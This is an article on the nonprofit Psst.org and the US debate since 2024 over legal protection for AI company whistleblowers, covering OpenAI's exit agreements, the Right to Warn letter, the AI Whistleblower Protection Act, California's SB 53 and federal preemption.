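# Psst.org in the debate over AI whistleblowing and the "right to warn" since 2024

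## The 2024 dispute over AI workers' silence and the founding of Psst

Psst.org, usually written Psst, is a nonprofit that gives free, confidential legal advice to people who work at technology companies, AI companies or government agencies and have seen something there that worries them. It also runs an encrypted online deposit box, the Psst Safe, where a worker can leave a concern and wait to hear whether someone else has a similar one. Three people with long experience of supporting whistleblowers founded Psst in September 2024. By then, people in the United States had been arguing publicly for some months about what AI company staff may tell outsiders about the risks of the systems they build, and what their employers may do to them if they speak. The argument grew out of the exit paperwork that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave departing staff.

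### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees at technology start-ups accept a lower salary in return for shares that could one day be worth millions. The shares vest over time, which means employees own them after a set period of service.

In mid-May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that people leaving OpenAI risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign a separation agreement. The agreement included a nondisclosure clause, which covered confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. According to the passage of Piper's story quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Nondisclosure clauses are common in the industry, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold,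 2025) points out that a non-disparagement clause reaches much further because it prohibits even criticism based on publicly known facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, announced on the internet forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

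Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for taking back equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Piper published leaked documents that made this harder to accept. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured...* (2024) recounted that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. They gave the company almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or to stop them selling it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* listed other executives whose signatures Vox had reported, including chief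 strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. The restrictive language had been standard since 2019. Kwon apologised to colleagues and said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Altman's signature on incorporation papers does not establish what he had read or remembered. His knowledge came up again in April 2025, when former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In a declaration attached to the brief, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Fortune, 2025).

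The leak also showed how OpenAI had dealt with people who hesitated to sign their termination documents, though most people signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. At least two employees asked for more time and met resistance; OpenAI told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". Another rejected the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. That threat was not much milder, because shares in a private company can't be traded on an exchange.

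OpenAI retreated on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also promised to delete the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees who had already agreed to it. The statement that Quartz reprinted excluded from this release anyone whose clause was "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

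The concession covered criticism and equity but did not lift the duty of confidentiality, and it depended on OpenAI keeping its word. Bullock and Arnold observe that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms had not changed, so any other AI company could still propose them. They add that courts might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but that the prospect of a lawsuit can keep a person quiet even if the company would lose.

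### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's retreat, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with 13 signatories. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven people signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company's recent assurances had evidently not persuaded those four that it was safe to sign openly. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

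The signatories addressed AI companies, not legislators, and asked them to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
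3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, since it would have a company tolerate some breaches of confidence. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but held that until then employees should stay free to go to the public. A company that wanted to keep its secrets internal would therefore have had a reason to create the channel described in the second principle.

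The signatories argued that these requests were needed because AI companies know a good deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, no duty to share it with civil society, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

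Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical AI company that finds in a routine internal evaluation that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It is doubtful that the company has broken any law at this point, though a resourceful prosecutor might find a crime after a disaster. It is therefore also doubtful that an employee fired for quietly taking the test results to a government agency would have any legal recourse. California's whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold call the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, covers only reports of violations of law.

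Reporters noticed at once that the letter contained hardly any specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one concrete complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts kept them from saying more. That may be right, but outsiders had no way to test it, because a person with little to report looks much the same to them as a person under a strict confidentiality agreement.

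### Which reports the law protects

A second challenge to OpenAI's contracts relied on existing law. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about a formal complaint they had filed. The letter became public on 13 July. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's announcement, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC; staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities; agreements that themselves broke securities law were confidential; and employees had to give up the whistleblower awards created by Congress. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI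 contract with a nondisclosure agreement, make the company inform past and current staff of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, then wrote to Altman on 1 August, worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". He asked for the revised contracts, and asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities and how the company had answered.

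Grassley's phrase "protected disclosure" is a legal term for a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends partly on its subject. Most statutes cover only breaches of law, but some protection extends further, to US federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public and to railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions. In 2024, neither Congress nor the states had extended similar protection to AI company staff.

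It also depends on who receives the report. There are three possibilities.

The first option is to report to the employer, through a manager, an internal hotline or the board. This exposes no secrets and may get a problem fixed quickly, but the Right to Warn letter objected that internal reports reach only "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

US law provides more deliberately for whistleblowing to the government than to any other recipient. The SEC pays for useful tips, and by Bullock and Arnold's figures it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The complaint against OpenAI alleged that the company had obstructed its employees' existing right to report to the government.

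Workers have much weaker legal protection when they speak to the public, including journalists and watchdog groups. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of danger made to officials or within the company, but not those made to the media. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a page on a secure tip service, warns that people in the United States can in some cases forfeit legal protection by going to journalists first. Bullock and Arnold defend this kind of limit, arguing that a law without one might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The limit hurts workers who are alarmed by something legal and have found no official willing to act on it. The third and fourth principles of the Right to Warn letter were meant for these workers.

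Workers seldom know which of these rules applies, and a mistake can end their career. Hush Line advises them to find a lawyer before telling anyone else.

### The founding of Psst

Psst began to offer that kind of advice after the events of the summer. It was founded three months after the Right to Warn letter and did not organise it. The letter does not mention Psst, and its 13 signatories were all current or former staff of AI companies, which Psst's founders were not. The founders have traced the idea for Psst to a different episode.

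Jennifer Gibson, a US lawyer based in Britain, was then running the whistleblower protection programme at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. She told Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) that during the war in Gaza, three people at Meta each held part of a story about how the company moderated posts. Two were dealing with different journalists and the third with a civil society group. "What happened is, the story never came out," Gibson said. In her account, isolation was more of an obstacle than any contract. Gibson has since spoken of a first-mover problem, in which several insiders share a concern but stay silent because nobody wants to be first.

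She had earlier spent ten years at Reprieve, a British human rights group, where she worked on US drone strikes and watched national security whistleblowers go to prison with little press attention. TIME reported that she also noticed people tended to fare better when they came forward in groups than when they did so alone. Psst based its design on this observation, which is a practitioner's impression rather than a measured result.

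Gibson's two co-founders had both done related work. Amber Scorah grew up as a Jehovah's Witness in Vancouver, left the community and publicly criticised its restrictions. She later co-founded Lioness, an organisation that helps people tell the press about misconduct at work. Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, had headed operations at The Signals Network. She argued that a new organisation was needed because supporting a handful of whistleblowers one at a time would never bring out enough information to hold companies to account.

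Psst covered government workers and the whole technology industry from the start, not only AI. It overlaps with the Right to Warn letter in the kind of concern it accepts. AIWI's *Psst*, a directory profile, says Psst has experience with matters that are "perhaps not illegal" but that the public or a regulator ought to know about, and observes that almost everything in AI fits this description because so little of it is regulated. The letter's signatories had identified the same gap. They wanted companies to close it by changing their own rules, whereas Psst set out to help individual workers raise such concerns with a lawyer's support.

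The founding board included people from well-known whistleblowing cases in other industries. Psst lists its members as Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber Files, documents about the ride-hailing company's lobbying; Ed Pierson, who warned about production of Boeing's 737 MAX; Kelly Richmond Pope, an expert on fraud; and Mary Inman, the chair, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for 30 years.

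Psst has remained small, with five employees in August 2025, according to Jones (2025), *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, a report for the news site Semafor. It also worked with a network of outside lawyers, who were either unpaid or on contingency, collecting a fee only if the client won money. Petras told Semafor that the funding came from a private tech foundation and individual donors. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier named the Silicon Valley Community Fund, a regional charity, as a source of the seed money, but the founders declined to identify the individuals. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any of those donors has a stake in the companies whose workers Psst advises. Psst also publicly sought money on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, to pay for engineering work on the Safe and for publicity among tech and government workers, including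 podcast spots.

In February 2026 Psst (2026) announced that Gibson, until then its legal director, had become executive director.

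## What Psst asked Congress for: the 2025 policy paper and the federal bill

Psst's most detailed public proposal on the law is a joint paper from June 2025, nine months after Psst was founded. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argued that AI workers need a federal law like those that already protect workers in aviation and mining. Two of the five authors, Jennifer Gibson and Kristin Brown, worked at Psst. Claudia Wilson came from the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group; Abra Ganz from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank; and Karl Koch from OAISIS, now called AIWI. They did not say who wrote which part, so Psst shares responsibility for the whole text, but no particular passage can be credited to it.

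The paper urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley had introduced a few weeks earlier, on 15 May. It also listed seven requirements for an ideal law. The bill does not meet several of them, but the paper did not point out the differences.

### Gaps in existing law

In June 2025, AI company workers who wanted legal protection for raising a concern still had to rely on laws written for other purposes. The closest were two federal statutes on financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities violations or several kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government, but many AI companies were privately held when the paper appeared. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC or the commodities regulator. Under either law, reporting a danger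 is not enough, and the worker has to connect it to a breach of law or to something that misled investors.

Wilson and colleagues describe one way to make that connection. If a company publicly promises to take safety measures and then doesn't, an employee can argue that it deceived its investors. They point out that employees of a company that promises nothing will have no such argument, even if it builds something just as dangerous. The reasoning is sound but weakly sourced. They attribute the theory to the 2024 SEC complaint against OpenAI, but cite a law firm's article from 2023, before anyone had filed that complaint. The four violations listed in the published summary of the complaint all concerned contract terms.

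State law offers little more protection. US employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, but 44 states make an exception for dismissals that offend public policy. According to the paper, courts have applied this exception to whistleblowers only if they could name a specific statute that the employer had violated. An AI worker worried about conduct that is legal cannot do that. The paper cites a law review article and an online textbook for this point and discusses no court decisions. New York's whistleblower statute, which the paper mentions, covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety, so some AI workers there may already have protection that others lack.

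The paper quotes three answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees by Koch's organisation to show that workers want a new law. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. The third knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

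This is weak evidence of demand. The survey was still unpublished, and the paper does not give the number of respondents or explain how they were recruited. The three quotations show that some AI workers feel this way, but not how many. The paper's proposals would also help some of these respondents more than others. Requiring companies to tell workers about their existing rights, as the paper proposes, would plainly have helped the third. The first feared treatment that a statute can forbid but that a worker will struggle to prove. The second leaned towards going to the press, and the paper does not propose that Congress protect anyone who does.

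### What the authors took from Boeing

The 2025 policy paper treats aviation as both a model and a warning. A federal statute, AIR21, protects workers who report air safety problems to their employer or the government. Workers who suffer retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. The paper particularly supports the statute's right to refuse work that a person reasonably believes would break aviation rules, because refusing can stop a dangerous activity while someone investigates.

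Psst cites the case of John Barnett, who blew the whistle at the aircraft maker Boeing, as a warning. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his complaint. Another three years passed before lawyers took his deposition, and he killed himself on its third day. His case shows that a worker can have a legal right against retaliation and still wait seven years for an answer, but it doesn't show how long complaints usually take or what part the delay played in his death.

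Wilson and colleagues also use Boeing as an example of the isolation that had led Gibson to help found Psst. Ten more employees came forward after another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died. Wilson and colleagues write that each Boeing whistleblower had seen hazards but did not know about the others, so none of them could describe the company's negligence as a whole. They argue that Boeing would have found the whistleblowers harder to dismiss if they had come forward together. That is plausible, but they don't compare Boeing with a case in which witnesses did act together. The publicity around the deaths may also have influenced the ten more than any knowledge of one another.

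A statute against retaliation would not have helped these witnesses find each other, and none of the seven requirements creates a way for isolated workers to do so. The closest is a proposal to protect anyone who helps a whistleblower, for instance by connecting them with legal or technical support, as Psst does.

### The trade-secrets objection

Companies often object that whistleblower laws let employees give away trade secrets, confidential information that gives a business an advantage over its competitors. In AI, trade secrets could include methods for training a model and possibly methods for testing its safety.

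Wilson and colleagues reply that a worker can often report a danger without revealing a secret. For example, the finding that a model is dangerous need not be secret, even if the company's testing methods are. If the evidence does contain secrets, the worker can give it only to the authorities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already exempts some disclosures to a lawyer, to government officials or in a sealed court filing. Giving the same material to a competitor or a newspaper remains illegal.

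The authors add that they know of few whistleblowers who harmed a company by exposing its trade secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Their example is Theranos, where three whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. They also cite a safety rule for hazardous chemicals that requires employers to disclose trade secrets to people investigating an accident. The rule is a loose precedent for whistleblowing, because the employer itself discloses the information and can require a confidentiality agreement first.

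The reply works well against the fear of leaks to competitors, but less well for the workers the paper is most meant to help. As the paper acknowledges, the existing exemption covers only information about a violation of law, so it does not protect someone who uses a trade secret to warn the government about a danger that breaks no law. The paper therefore asks Congress to widen the exemption to cover significant risks to public welfare.

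### The seven requirements and the bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) fully meets some of the seven requirements, partly meets others and does not meet two.

| Requirement | What Wilson and colleagues ask for | Text of S.1792, U.S. Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protected reports | Breaches of state or federal law, significant risks to public welfare, and broken public commitments. No company policy may prevent such reports. | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. |
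| 2. Retaliation | No punishment for reports within the company or to government, or for refusing unlawful or dangerous work. Once the worker makes an initial case, the employer must disprove the link. | No punishment for reports within the company or to government. No right to refuse work. The burden of proof follows aviation law. |
| 3. People | Employees, contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers, board members, interns, and anyone who helps a whistleblower. | Current and former employees and independent contractors. |
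| 4. Contracts | Secrecy and arbitration clauses cannot block a protected report, and workers cannot sign the protection away. | No contract, policy or arbitration agreement can waive the worker's rights. |
| 5. Trade secrets | Workers may share them with oversight bodies to report a danger, even a legal one. | No provision. |
| 6. Delay | After 180 days without a final decision, the worker may go to federal court and have a jury. | The same, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. |
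| 7. Notice | Companies must tell workers about their rights in a way that gets through to them. | No provision. |

The bill is closest to the paper in its procedure. It sends complaints to the Department of Labor under the rules of AIR21, the statute under which Barnett waited, but would let a worker in his position go to court after about six months. AIR21's burden of proof favours the worker, who has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Workers who win would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs.

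The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, but only if they have first complained to the department. If AIR21's 90-day limit applies to that complaint, a worker who misses it could lose the chance both to complain and to sue.

The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate the problem or stop it. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, summarised the test as good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter. The worker need not be right, but must "reasonably" believe that there is a violation, so a sincere but far-fetched belief would fail.

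The definition of a violation is a larger problem. A danger counts only if there is also a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique that AIWI and CARMA published in July 2026, recommend deleting those words. They object that no other federal whistleblower law contains them and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. An employer could point to a cosmetic measure and claim that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues probably overstate the problem when they write that the worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, because a reasonable belief in both should be enough. But a worker who tells a manager about a danger on the day it is discovered has given the company no chance to respond, so there may not yet be any failure for the worker to report.

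The bill does not mention trade secrets, which could cause trouble too. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. An employer could argue that disclosing a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law is unlawful, because the existing exemption does not cover it. The waiver clause might not defeat that argument, because it overrides contracts and policies, and trade-secret law is a statute.

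### A worked example

Suppose an AI company publishes a promise never to release a model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. It pays an independent contractor to test its next model, and the contractor finds that the model gives this kind of help. No law forbids the release, and the company decides to go ahead. The contractor objects to the head of testing and then writes to a member of Congress, and the company ends the contract.

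Under the paper's proposal, the risk to public welfare and the broken promise would each give the contractor grounds for protection. The contractor could also refuse to continue the work and could include secret test records in the letter to Congress.

The bill would cover the contractor and disclosures to both recipients. The broken promise alone would not qualify the disclosure for protection. The contractor would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The company's decision to release the model unchanged makes that failure easy to argue. If the company had first added a filter that the contractor thought useless, the two sides could dispute for years whether the filter was an appropriate response. Disclosing the test records would also raise the trade-secrets problem.

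The proposals differ more when the promise concerns something less dramatic. If the company had promised to publish its safety tests before every release and quietly stopped, but the model itself seemed harmless, the paper's proposal would protect the contractor for reporting it. The bill would not, unless the broken promise also violated federal law, for example by deceiving investors. The contractor could not safely go to a journalist under either proposal.

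### Support for the bill and proposals to change it

Psst also backed the bill in a joint letter of 10 June 2025 to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it. A release from the Office of Sen. Grassley lists Psst among the 22 signatories, along with The Signals Network (Gibson's former employer) and groups concerned with consumer rights, labour and AI safety. The signatories wrote that insiders had often been the first to warn about dangerous conduct that was not yet illegal, cited the Right to Warn letter as evidence that workers were afraid to speak, and asked Cassidy to make the bill a priority. They requested no changes to the bill, so Psst's signature shows that it supported the bill as it stood, but does not show who drafted the letter.

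Supporters also presented the bill as a security measure. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another signatory, called AI transparency "a public interest and national security imperative" in a release from the Office of Sen. Coons (2025). This security concern may help explain why the bill protects reports about the theft of advanced AI, a category the June paper does not single out.

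The July 2026 critique is much more demanding. Koch and Ganz, who helped write the 2025 paper, were among the critique's four authors, but nobody from Psst was. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to enact the bill, preferably with amendments. Some of these amendments revive the 2025 paper's requests to protect reports about breaches of state AI law, people who help a whistleblower, and workers who refuse unlawful orders.

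The critics also explain why the definition of a covered worker matters so much in AI. Companies often let outside organisations test a model before release under unpaid partnerships. A researcher at one of these organisations may discover that the company has reported its test results selectively, yet have no employment relationship with the company. The critics would extend the definition to anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

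Gitau and colleagues return to the problem of secrecy clauses, which OpenAI's exit agreements had exposed. The bill would stop a company from enforcing such a clause against a protected report, but the company could still put the clause in its contracts, and this could deter workers from reporting. The 2025 paper's proposed ban on policies that prevent disclosure would have dealt with this problem. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar ban, modelled on an SEC rule that makes it unlawful to impede people from contacting the commission.

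Other proposals concern pressures that the 2025 paper did not address. Median self-reported pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether lost unvested shares count as back pay, and the critics want the bill to include them explicitly. They also want protection for foreign workers whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

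The 2026 critics depart most sharply from the 2025 paper on public disclosure. The paper accepted a ban on disclosing trade secrets to the public and asked for protection only for reports made within the company or to the government. The critics would protect a worker who goes public after official channels have failed, when those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is much closer to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Psst has made no known public statement on the proposal, and although two of Psst's former co-authors are among the critics, that does not make it Psst's position. The critics did not ask for protection of reports about broken public commitments, a wider trade-secrets exemption or a duty to inform staff, all of which Psst had requested and the bill lacks.

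### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the Senate bill with two Republican co-sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democratic ones, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. It then went to Cassidy's committee. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed no committee activity in July 2026. A companion bill, H.R.3460, is before the House.

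In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered a nearly identical version of the whistleblower bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, judged this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

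A rival draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also appeared in June. The California Republican prepared it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has its own section against retaliation. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups had already rejected overriding state laws in exchange for whistleblower protections.

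By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had enacted the whistleblower protections in any of these forms. If S.1792 and H.R.3460 do not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

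## The joint letters: California's SB 53, federal preemption, company policies and Europe

Psst has also joined the debate by signing letters with other organisations. Its signature shows that it publicly supported the text, but not who wrote it or whether the letter influenced anyone. Signatories may also have doubts about a law their letter praises, as The Signals Network did about California's AI law, SB 53.

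In the most substantial of these letters, dated 2 December 2025, ten organisations and seven individuals wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress to oppose preemption, meaning any federal measure that would override state AI laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025), a signatory, published it as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. The National Whistleblower Center probably led the effort, since its name is listed first, apart from the alphabetical list that includes Psst. The individuals included Kokotajlo and Hilton, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter.

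### The December letter

The signatories argued that preemption would deprive AI whistleblowers of three kinds of protection. It would remove state safety standards, which define the risks that employees can report. It would make the state laws that protect people who report violations ineffective. And it would end SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

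The least obvious argument, about violations, is that Congress can remove an employee's protection without repealing the whistleblower law. Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents and forbids them to fire employees for reporting violations. A manager hides an incident, and an employee tells state officials. If Congress then overrides the duty to report incidents, the ban on retaliation remains, but it no longer protects the employee because hiding an incident is no longer a violation.

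How much workers would lose depends on how Congress words the measure. The signatories wrote that preemption would "eliminate any safety standards for AI". That is too strong, because federal law and general state laws, such as those against fraud, could still apply. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are also part of California's Labor Code, so a measure aimed at AI development might leave them in force.

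The signatories' examples are weaker than their reasoning. They cited Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose family is suing OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs. The signatories wrote that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company, and that state laws aim to fill this gap. But SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would not have covered such a report, because it applies only where more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or where the damage could exceed $1 billion. Their other example, Meta's internal guidelines allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, became public through documents given to the media. SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosures to the media, and neither would the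 AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA).

The signatories supported the AIWPA but wrote that Congress must never trade it for preemption. First, they argued that with preemption, workers would be risking their livelihoods to report problems that no official had the power to correct. This objection is serious, because a law against retaliation does not oblige anyone to act on a report. Second, they wrote that the AIWPA needs "meaningful AI laws" whose violations employees can report. This argument is less consistent with the bill's terms, under which a breach of a California AI law would not count as a violation, whether or not Congress preempted that law.

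### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Nine days after the letter, President Trump issued an executive order to prevent what he called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Representative Jay Obernolte made a broader case for his draft bill, saying that a clear federal framework would promote innovation, protect Americans from emerging risks and keep the United States ahead in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

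The practical argument for federal preemption is that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state. If several states require different tests and reports, the company must satisfy all of them, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for people who never voted there. Uniform rules would also help workers, because two people doing the same job for the same company can have different rights if they work in different states. California's legislators accepted the same logic within the state when they used SB 53 to stop cities and counties from regulating the most advanced models.

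The December signatories wrote that the federal government could enact national standards if it wanted uniformity, but that Congress should not remove state protections to achieve it.

### Preemption since December 2025

By 29 November 2026, no attempt to override state AI laws had become a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In his order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the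 president nor the commission can preempt state law.

In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, based on giving people notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 law, but no court had ruled yet. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change. Still, the result for potential whistleblowers is what the December signatories had feared, because employees cannot report a company for breaching testing requirements that the state has removed.

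The June 2026 draft House bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan paired an override of state laws with a section against retaliation, which was close to the trade that the signatories had refused. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The letter predates the draft by six months, so Psst's signature shows its view of such a trade in general but not of this draft's terms.

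A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Its sponsors drew it from the larger draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Broadband Breakfast article does not list whistleblower protection among these areas. But employees can report violations of SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting, so overriding those rules would indirectly weaken whistleblower protection. However, the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing duties would survive.

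On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. That would address much of the objection in the December letter, but a court or an agency would still have to decide which of two quite different laws protects people more. The bill will next be tested in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

### What SB 53 protects

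SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large.

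California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and SB 53 created new violations to report. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and not mislead the public about its compliance. If it promises certain safety tests in its framework and quietly stops running them, any employee who tells the authorities is protected. This partly provides what Psst requested in its June 2025 paper, which was protection for people who report broken public commitments.

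The December letter praised a different provision, which protects reports of danger even when the company has broken no law. State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, called this a "very bold new step", but San Francisco Public Press found that whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles, railways and California health care already protected people who report hazards that are not illegal.

SB 53 offers this protection only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, an engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming cannot be sure of protection.

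Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members too, but amendments excluded them in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The removal leaves out the contractors whom companies hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting them.

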